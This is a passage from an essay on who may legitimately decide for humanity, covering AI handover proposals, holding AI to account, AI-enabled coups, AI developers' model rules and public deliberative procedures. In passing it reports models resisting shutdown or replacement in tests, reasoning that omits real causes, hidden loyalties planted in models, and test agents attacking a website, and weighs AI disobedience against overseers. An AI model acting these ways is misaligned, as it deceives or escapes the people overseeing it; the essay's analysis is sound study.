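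The weaker proposals leave people more power to object, but they also have problems. The name "Kemalist" recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new regime hanged the deposed prime minister. Soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any leader have to judge for themselves when a leader has betrayed it.

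President Claude has a good answer to Estlund's question of what makes it boss, because voters elected it. But only Americans would have voted, and they would have chosen it for only one term. Sieyès thought that a nation could not bind itself, so even a vote to hand over power permanently would not bind the next year's electorate. In the Parliament of Angels, each AI represents a citizen and votes as she would if she were wiser and had more time. When it votes against her stated opinion, she has to work out whether it understands her better than she understands herself or has misunderstood her.

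*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal with a similar name, describes how a superintelligence might keep the peace. In one example, it warns Russia that an invasion of Poland will fail and, if Russia invades anyway, destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Most people in Poland would be grateful. But every government would keep its army only as long as the superintelligence allowed, and the states that built it might have written in exceptions for themselves.

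Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, criticises the fifth proposal in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She quotes Alexander as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" once "we" have determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. She asks how anyone could determine that, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. The word "our" plays the same role here as the balloon founder's fourth premise. If the people who must be satisfied are a few hundred researchers in California, they are deciding for everyone, even if they decide only once.

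Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the essay, so her impression that many people there expect or welcome a handover may not be typical. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also said that people in the industry share the intuition that a handover is inevitable, though not the belief that it is good. His essay version, *The Silent Consensus*, describes how a handover could happen without anyone choosing it. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let AI run it, and their competitors have the same incentive.

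That forecast may be accurate, but it gives nobody a right to carry out a handover. Some of the people who call a handover inevitable are also building the systems that would make it happen.

### "Word for word"

On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that leaders of other AI companies were objecting to the view, which its sources called widespread at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent systems make some decisions for them. Dario Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions, and that even if this were true, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

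This is Estlund's reply in plainer language, and most of it also applies to AI. One familiar objection to autocrats, that they enrich themselves and their families, does not, because an aligned AI would by definition have no such wish. Amodei's argument still applies because it concerns who has the right to decide, whatever the ruler's motives.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that Amodei supports handover. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism*. He finds Amodei's denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and the closest he found to a contrary statement was a company slide from 2023. But he wonders what "democratic control" would mean in practice. Apart from not building superintelligent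 AI, he knows of no plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad.

Amodei also distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and he has mixed views on automating those tasks. If Ball is right, the distinction is hard to maintain, because a government that has automated tax, policing and defence one task at a time may have few ways left to govern without AI. A legitimate democratic process would presumably also cover whether to build such systems at all, and no electorate has voted on that.

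Amodei's argument doesn't fully answer a more philosophical case for handover. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the worry that obedient AIs would lock in the moral errors of people alive today. Past majorities accepted slavery, and some present practices may look as bad in two centuries. The essay therefore favours handing power to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics and then do what they conclude is best, even if that differs a good deal from what people do now. But people watching an AI's behaviour might not be able to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or gone wrong. An AI with a good moral argument could also publish it. Abolitionists had to persuade people, and a machine that reasons better than they did should find persuasion easier.

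*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests a more cautious handoff, in which AIs would stay at roughly human intelligence and pursue minimal goals, such as preventing coups and protecting public debate from manipulation. This would leave far more decisions to people, though somebody would still have to judge what counts as manipulation.

### Holding a machine to account

An inquiry would have difficulty at every stage of holding the grid system to account, in Bovens's sense, from questioning it to imposing consequences.

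The system has no money to lose and no reputation among friends. Engineers can retrain it, which may prevent it from doing the same thing again, but that is more like a repair than a punishment. In some tests, models from several developers have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. If a system cares about avoiding shutdown, the threat of it might deter the system, but would also give it a reason to hide what it had done.

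An AI system is harder to remove than a government minister. A minister has a deputy, and the civil service can run for a while without either. If an AI system runs the electricity grid and nobody remembers how to balance it by hand, the operators have the formal power to switch the system off but can't use it in practice. The replacement may also be just a new version of the same model.

If the inquiry asks the system why it kept running, it will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not be the real reason. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which write out their reasoning often leave out information that changed their answers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, invent plausible reasons for their choices. An inquiry checks a minister's account against emails and witnesses. With a machine, it has the advantage of being able to rerun the same night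 a thousand times with small changes and see what makes the system behave differently, but only if the company that owns the model cooperates.

Copies of an AI system may also share their errors. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 98 percent of the time, but a majority of 101 identical copies will be right only 60 percent of the time.

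Real copies would usually fall somewhere in between, because they see different inputs. If *N* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, then averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

A thousand copies of a model with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent advisers, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they are equivalent to only about ten. When a thousand copies agree that humanity needs something, a government should count them as a handful of advisers at most.

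A shared error in ordinary software has already done widespread harm. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on the evidence of an accounting system called Horizon that sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having the problem. Horizon ran in thousands of branches, so each new shortfall looked like another dishonest postmaster when it should have raised doubts about the software. But an engineer who finds an error in shared software can correct it everywhere at once.

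### The responsibility gap

If the grid system's decision kills people, there may be nobody to blame, according to the argument the philosopher Andreas Matthias made in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns can do things that neither could have foreseen, and the machine itself is not a suitable target for blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He could not find anyone it would be fair to punish if such a weapon committed a war crime, and he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

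Several philosophers think the gap is smaller than this. Someone who releases a system she knows is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite she didn't expect. Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that most such machines act under human supervision and for human purposes, so the people who supervise them and can change how they work are usually responsible.

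Courts can also decide who pays. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

These replies work well when a system has an owner who can afford the damages. They work less well for a system that governs, because no company could compensate a whole country, and the officials who installed the system might no longer be able to change it. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients might be glad to let a machine choose. But a minister who wanted to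 close a hospital could also use the gap to avoid blame, by saying that the system had decided.

### Doing without other people

*Machine god metaphors eat your brain* objects that arguments about good and evil machine gods omit information people need to understand what is happening now. For example, the metaphor leaves out that somebody would own the god's computers. A small group of people might use an AI to take power long before an AI could do so by itself.

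David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that even a tyrant depends on opinion. A sultan could force his subjects to obey, but he had to persuade his own guards, because they could refuse. President Yoon Suk Yeol depended on his soldiers in the same way when he declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow and reluctant, and within hours enough members had got into the building to vote the decree down. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

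Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass unnoticed into every army or ministry that used it.
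- A few people at a company or in a government could have the only access to an AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

To guard against these, they recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable systems. In *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version*, Fisher similarly fears that the United States may lose its freedom if it automates the army and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on them.

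*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* goes further, imagining that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. The programme defeats the army sent by the president and ignores a law passed by Congress. Nearly everything in the story follows from the assumption that the machine can defeat any opposition. Davidson and his colleagues assume much less. In their scenario, a government would first have to automate a large part of its forces, which would take years and which a legislature could see happening.

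Such a group could claim to act for humanity by saying that careless rivals were close to building something catastrophic and that one responsible team had to stop them. Until now, anyone with a plan like that has needed thousands of helpers and has had to persuade them that the claim was true. This is an unreliable check, since many bad causes have attracted enough helpers, but a group that can use AI instead avoids it entirely. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Such a threat would have less force against a company whose models did most of the work, whether its staff were right or wrong.

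AI can also help the people who are supposed to check power. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier points out that legislators could use it to hear from more of their constituents and to draft bills without relying on lobbyists. This would help somewhat against a slow takeover by the executive, but it would not have kept the soldiers out of the assembly in Seoul.

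### What two companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Anthropic's is called a constitution and dates from January 2026. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec and has gone through several versions. This comparison uses those from late 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution for Claude | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
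| Oversight | Not undermining legitimate human oversight comes before Claude's other values, for now | Models follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users |
| Disagreement | Claude may object and refuse, but may not deceive, sabotage, escape or resist shutdown | Models may refuse harmful requests, but may not evade shutdown or act as enforcers of law or morality |
| Illegitimate power | Claude must never help anyone, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate control | OpenAI rules out mass surveillance, manipulation and uses that erode civic participation |
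| Benefiting humanity | Claude should care about it, within the limits above | Models should bear it in mind when interpreting rules, and not pursue it directly unless told to |

OpenAI's last rule is a direct answer to Asimov. A model that follows it can't conclude that the good of humanity gives it a right to act, because it has no permission to act on humanity's behalf. OpenAI also states that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, though in practice OpenAI is at the top of the chain of command.

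Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so Claude might have bad values without knowing it, and that people cannot yet check a model's motives well enough to tell. It also answers Estlund's question about itself, saying that it has the final word on Claude's oversight because present laws and norms make it responsible, not because it is especially wise, and that a model that chose its own overseer would already have gone rogue. Anthropic says that coups have always needed many people's help, and it wants Claude to refuse to give its own. Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether they are acting openly.

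Anthropic's rules consistently distinguish between refusing and imposing. If somebody stole Claude, or if Anthropic behaved monstrously, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should not lie or fight back. Stanislav Petrov came fairly close to this model when he gave his superiors an honest opinion that they could overrule.

A document cannot make a model behave well. OpenAI had already published its rules when hundreds of its test agents attacked Hugging Face.

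One objection is that a good system would sometimes be right to disobey. Anthropic concedes that a model which never goes rogue will not do so even when that would be the ethical thing to do, and hopes that little will be lost as a result. Suppose the order to shut down comes from an operator who wants the blackout because he is helping with a coup. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could refuse to help him, but it could not stop him from switching it off.

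Some arithmetic shows why a developer might accept this. Suppose that disobedience is justified in one case in a thousand, and that a very good system recognises 99 percent of those cases but wrongly judges disobedience to be justified in 1 percent of the others. In a million cases it will disobey correctly 990 times and wrongly 9,990 times, with equal confidence each time, so about ten out of every eleven acts of disobedience will be mistakes.

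The calculation is not conclusive, because one justified act of disobedience might prevent a disaster that outweighs thousands of small mistakes. The case for disobedience would also be stronger if the system raised fewer false alarms, or if people could examine its reasons before it acted. But if people can examine its reasons in time, the system can usually persuade them and doesn't need to disobey.

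A rule against helping with coups also requires judgement. After a disputed election, both candidates may order the army to defend the constitution, and a model following the rule has to decide which of them has the legal authority to give that order. Davidson's proposals depend on models making that decision well. If every military system runs on the same model, one mistake about the law could decide who governs, so it would be safer for an army to buy from several developers, as Davidson and his colleagues suggest.

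The grid system has no harmless way to refuse, because millions of people depend on it. Under either company's rules, it should warn the operators that a blackout will kill people and suggest waiting until the hospitals have started their generators. If the operators confirm the order, it should shut down, even though some people it could have saved will die if they are wrong. The country can make such deaths less likely by keeping enough engineers who can run the grid by hand.

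## What procedures could give such a claim authority?

The grid system can warn its operators and leave the decision to them, but someone who claims to act for humanity has nobody equivalent to defer to. The balloon founder can apply to his country's permit office, but no office issues permits on behalf of everyone alive, so he can say that he ignored one country and not the world. That excuse would be weaker if he had somewhere else to take his claim. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed several procedures, which differ in whom they include, whether anyone has to obey the result, and whether participants can reject a technology altogether.

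### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked 1,002 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants roughly matched the country by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website for large online discussions, to vote on rules that other people had suggested, and could suggest new ones after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

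The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85 percent support in each group. If 95 percent of the larger group and only 20 percent of the smaller group had liked a statement, most participants would have favoured it, but it would have scored 0.19 and failed.

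The scoring in this process is much stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Its weakness is that it drops the questions that divide people. Under one statement, the AI would put the common good above individual rights, and under another it would do roughly the reverse. Neither passed. An AI system that claimed to act for humanity would need at least the first permission, which the thousand Americans who took part did not agree to give.

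The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public cared more about objectivity and about access for people with disabilities, and one of its rules closely followed Asimov's First Law. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing had been faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the work, calls the difference in bias "clear but small" and admits to many judgement calls.

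Two of those choices affect whether the result can be called the public's. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in trials without this filter many people had sent in confused or irrelevant statements. The question also assumed that Anthropic would build a chatbot, so participants who wanted none had no good way to say so. The company was free to ignore the answers, but according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, it took at least one principle, on disability rights, from the exercise.

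### Publishing rules and having the right to make them

Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with a much longer one in January 2026. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri credits the company with serious work but complains that the new document does not mention the public exercise or use its lessons. His main point is that transparency differs from legitimacy. Anybody can read what Anthropic wants Claude to do, but, he writes, "Publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs." A team in San Francisco chose the values of a model that is used in dozens of countries.

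Abiri also says that an overlap of 50 percent means a divergence of 50 percent. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers counted the ideas by hand and held the exercise only once, so nobody knows how far a second thousand Americans would have differed from the first. His distinction doesn't depend on the figure, though. Even if the two documents had matched word for word, Anthropic would have guessed well without having anyone's permission.

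His alternative appears in *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024). A country would write its own AI constitution in four stages:

1. Schools, workshops and public campaigns teach people about AI and what such a constitution does.
2. Anyone can contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations.
3. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives of affected groups writes the text, partly in private so that its members can bargain and change their minds.
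4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps in a referendum.

Governments and companies would then have to train every AI model above a certain size or ability on the result. A person who thought a lending system had broken a rule against discrimination could challenge it in an AI court. Developers would use the court's decisions as training examples for later models, since they cannot afford to retrain a model after every judgment.

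Of the proposals for public drafting, this one comes closest to authorisation in Hobbes's sense, because people would approve the rules before the rules applied to them. But it would not authorise anyone to act for humanity, and Abiri does not want it to. He thinks legitimacy comes from argument within a particular political community, and he criticises Anthropic for addressing "humanity" instead. Twenty countries could therefore have twenty AI constitutions. He accepts that large companies may not want to adapt their models to each one, and that small or poor countries may be unable to make them do so. Voters could reject a draft, but the vote would cover only how companies train their models, not whether to have such models.

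Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council that a government could set up more easily. Its members, 100 randomly chosen Americans, would serve for two years after three months of lessons about AI. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Other companies could ignore the council, though Frazier expects many private customers to ask for the same standard.

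The council would have real influence because the federal government buys so much. But it would have to choose between texts that other people had written, without the option of rejecting them all, and experts from government and industry would prepare its lessons. It also might not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If one of the three constitutions had forbidden mass surveillance, the Pentagon could have bought from a company that followed a different one.

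### A hundred people for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to draw its members from all of humanity. Its organisers used a map of the world's population to pick 100 places at random, giving more populous places a higher chance. Organisations near each place found several people willing to take part, and a second lottery chose 100 members who together resembled humanity in traits such as age, gender and education. Many of them were poor, and many needed an interpreter or help getting online. They met by video for 68 hours over eleven weeks to discuss how humanity could deal with the climate crisis fairly and effectively.

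The members wrote a declaration and presented it around the time of COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The governments there had no duty to answer it. The organisers have since worked with Brazil on a successor linked to the COP30 conference of 2025. Companies have used the method too. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries for online discussions about bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the subject and would decide what to do about the recommendations.

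The balloon founder could submit his plan to an assembly like this one, and the monsoon farmers would have a fair chance of being members. If the members heard from his critics and still supported him, he would have better evidence than any founder has had that people in general might accept the launch. But he would not have their authorisation, because the other eight billion people would not have chosen the assembly's hundred members and could not dismiss them.

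### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach more people but give each of them less time to think. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Statement on Superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never, while 5 percent wanted it as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban and so had an obvious interest in this result, but another poll that year, whose sponsor had quite different aims, pointed the same way. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, and found that 80 percent of Americans preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

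People agree less about who should make the rules. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The United States and China, the least trusted of the four, build nearly all of the most powerful models.

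These figures bear on what humanity would want. They can show that a claimant is wrong to say everyone supports him, but they can't give him a right to decide. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain why even a perfect poll couldn't give him that right. People form many of their political preferences while they argue and choose, so the public doesn't have a complete set of preferences for a poll to measure. An ordinary poll records quick answers to questions someone else framed. A deliberative poll, which lets a sample of people learn and debate first, records what the public might think after doing the same.

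AI may make such summaries much better, because a language model can process a million free-form answers and suggest a statement that most respondents would accept. Revel and Pénigaud recommend treating its output as a compass, never as a binding decision. They recall Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews one "voter of the year" and then works out who should govern. Even if Multivac predicted every election correctly, voters would have lost the chance to choose differently from its prediction.

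### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Assemblies and polls also depend on what people know about the technology, and most of that comes from the companies. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that each company first let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, a step Anthropic promised to take on its own. They can check during training, before there is a finished model to test, whether the company is doing what it says.

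By mid-October six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had desks, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. METR cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

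OpenAI's November agreements are more limited. Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, will keep a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

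Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two firms already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that there are too few evaluators. He says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

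Even excellent evaluators would represent nobody. They can be very useful to a forum in Bovens's sense, such as a parliament, by telling it that a company's claims are false, but the evaluators cannot impose the consequences themselves.

### Governments acting together

A public agency could impose them. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and for an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous one, much as the American aviation authority can ground an aircraft (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal). But one country's agency would answer only to that country, a weakness it would share with the balloon regulator.

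The other two steps in Amodei's September essay go beyond one country. In the second, which he calls "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Citizens would take part only through their governments, whose support he thinks some of these agreements would legally need. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, he wants to keep China behind by restricting its access to chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

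Amodei came closer to supporting joint oversight when CBS asked him that month whether he would give up his technology to the government. In his answer, reproduced in the newsletter Obsolete, he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which would be "the work of years". His follow-up essay in November proposes principles for AI laws and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily. No group of democracies has yet taken joint charge of an AI company, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September involves only one government.

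An older proposal shows how hard the work would be. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under an international authority, much as Franck's committee had hoped. The Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up its programme first. The Soviet government refused. A country that leads in a technology can propose joint control at little risk, but the countries behind it will want to know whether it would keep its lead.

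The widest forum is still the United Nations. Its new scientific panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and report annually on what is known about AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The resolution that created the panel covers only non-military uses of AI and says the panel's reports should not prescribe policy. It also set up a regular dialogue between governments, where they can hear objections from countries that build no AI. The first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

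| Procedure | Whom it includes | Whether the result binds | Whether it can reject the technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public drafting, 2023 | 1,002 American adults familiar with AI | No | No |
| Abiri's public constitution | The citizens of one country or region | Yes, for powerful models there | Only the rules for training it |
| Frazier's council | 100 random Americans | Only companies that want federal contracts | No |
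| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people drawn from the whole world | No | It could advise against one |
| Embedded evaluators | Experts chosen by the companies | No | No, but they can publish warnings |
| National testing agency | One country's citizens, through their government | Yes | It can block a model |
| Joint oversight by democracies | The citizens of several countries, through their governments | If the governments agree | In principle, yes |
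| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts and nearly all governments | No | No |

The procedures open to the most people are not binding, while binding procedures cover only part of humanity. Few of either kind ask whether the technology should be built at all, which is the first question a sceptic would ask. Obsolete complains that AI companies ask the public how it would adjust AI but never whether AI should exist, and calls the 2023 exercise little more than "market research". The complaint accurately describes what the public has been asked, but it goes too far in assuming that the public would say no. People who distrust AI companies might still vote to build a system if they were promised it would cure their children.

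### Slow, small and easy to capture

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He has said that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he would not involve them today because legislation is slow.

The Global Assembly did its work in eleven weeks, though legislation is often slow. Frazier's council could meet again whenever a government laboratory found that the current rules were no longer adequate for new models. Amodei hopes that pacing frontier development could provide "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. A country could hold several assemblies and a referendum in that time, so people who set the pace of a technology have little basis for claiming that there is no time to consult anyone.

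A random sample of 1,000 people measures a yes-or-no opinion to within about three percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about ten, whatever the country's population, so the worry about small samples is partly mistaken. But a small sample can easily miss small groups. If 100 people were drawn at random from the whole world, a nation of eight million would have roughly a one in ten chance of having even one member. The island nation most at risk from a launch would probably have none, so a world assembly should hear such people as witnesses even when the lottery misses them.

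A vote can grant permission, while a larger sample would only add evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed the following year. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system almost unanimously. The proposal won about 58 percent of the vote in a 2005 referendum but failed because the government had required 60 percent. If the assembly's decision had been final, voters could not have stopped it. Countries could vote separately on a recommendation, as the American states did on their constitution, since no government could easily hold a worldwide referendum.

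The hardest of these objections to answer is that a sponsor can capture the assembly it pays for, by choosing the question, the experts and the moderators, and then deciding which answers to use. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe "participation-washing", in which organisations invite people to take part but give them no power to decide. A promise made beforehand helps only a little. President Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention in 2019 that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but in 2020 he rejected three and his government weakened others.

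The remedy is to divide the sponsor's powers. A company could pay into a fund that a parliament controls, while an independent body draws the members and lets critics choose half of the witnesses. The question could include the option of building nothing. A statute could require the parliament to vote on the result within a few months. Because the company would face a real risk of losing, its willingness to take part would be a good test of whether it wanted the public's permission or only its endorsement.

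### Permission that runs out

Some dangers require action in less than eleven weeks. A legislature can prepare for these by letting someone act first, with permission that lapses unless another body approves it. Article 77 of Italy's constitution lets the government issue a decree with the force of law in an urgent case, but the decree loses effect retroactively if parliament does not convert it into law within 60 days. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly lets the president use armed force without approval from Congress for 60 days, plus up to 30 more for withdrawal.

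This arrangement allows for urgency but leaves the claimant to bear the risk of delay. A regulator who does nothing during an ordinary review stops the project, whereas a legislature that does nothing when asked to ratify a completed act lets it stand. Permission that lapses gives the claimant time to deal with the immediate danger, after which inaction counts as refusal. The period is also too short for the act to change the people who vote on it much.

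This procedure suits stopping things better than starting them. Suppose that four embedded evaluators could each halt a training run, and that each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so by mistake. Together they would wrongly halt about 34 percent of runs. If the halts were permanent, the company would lose about a third of its good projects. If each halt lapsed after 30 days unless a public agency confirmed it, the average delay would be about ten days per run. Patients waiting for an AI-designed drug would still get it, but later.

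The effects of a release can outlast a temporary permission. If a company publishes the full files of an AI model, people will keep copies long after the permission ends. The founder could perhaps use a temporary permission to release a few kilograms of particles for a month, with instruments on board, and then stop. But a release large enough to shift the monsoon could ruin harvests, and that harm would remain even if the particles came down on schedule.

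Claimants also look for ways to keep acting after the deadline. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations over Libya after 60 days without approval from Congress, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". Italian governments used to reissue decrees that were about to lapse, sometimes for years, until the Constitutional Court forbade the practice in 1996. A rule for emergency launches or halts would therefore have to specify who can extend the permission, and exclude the person who requested it.
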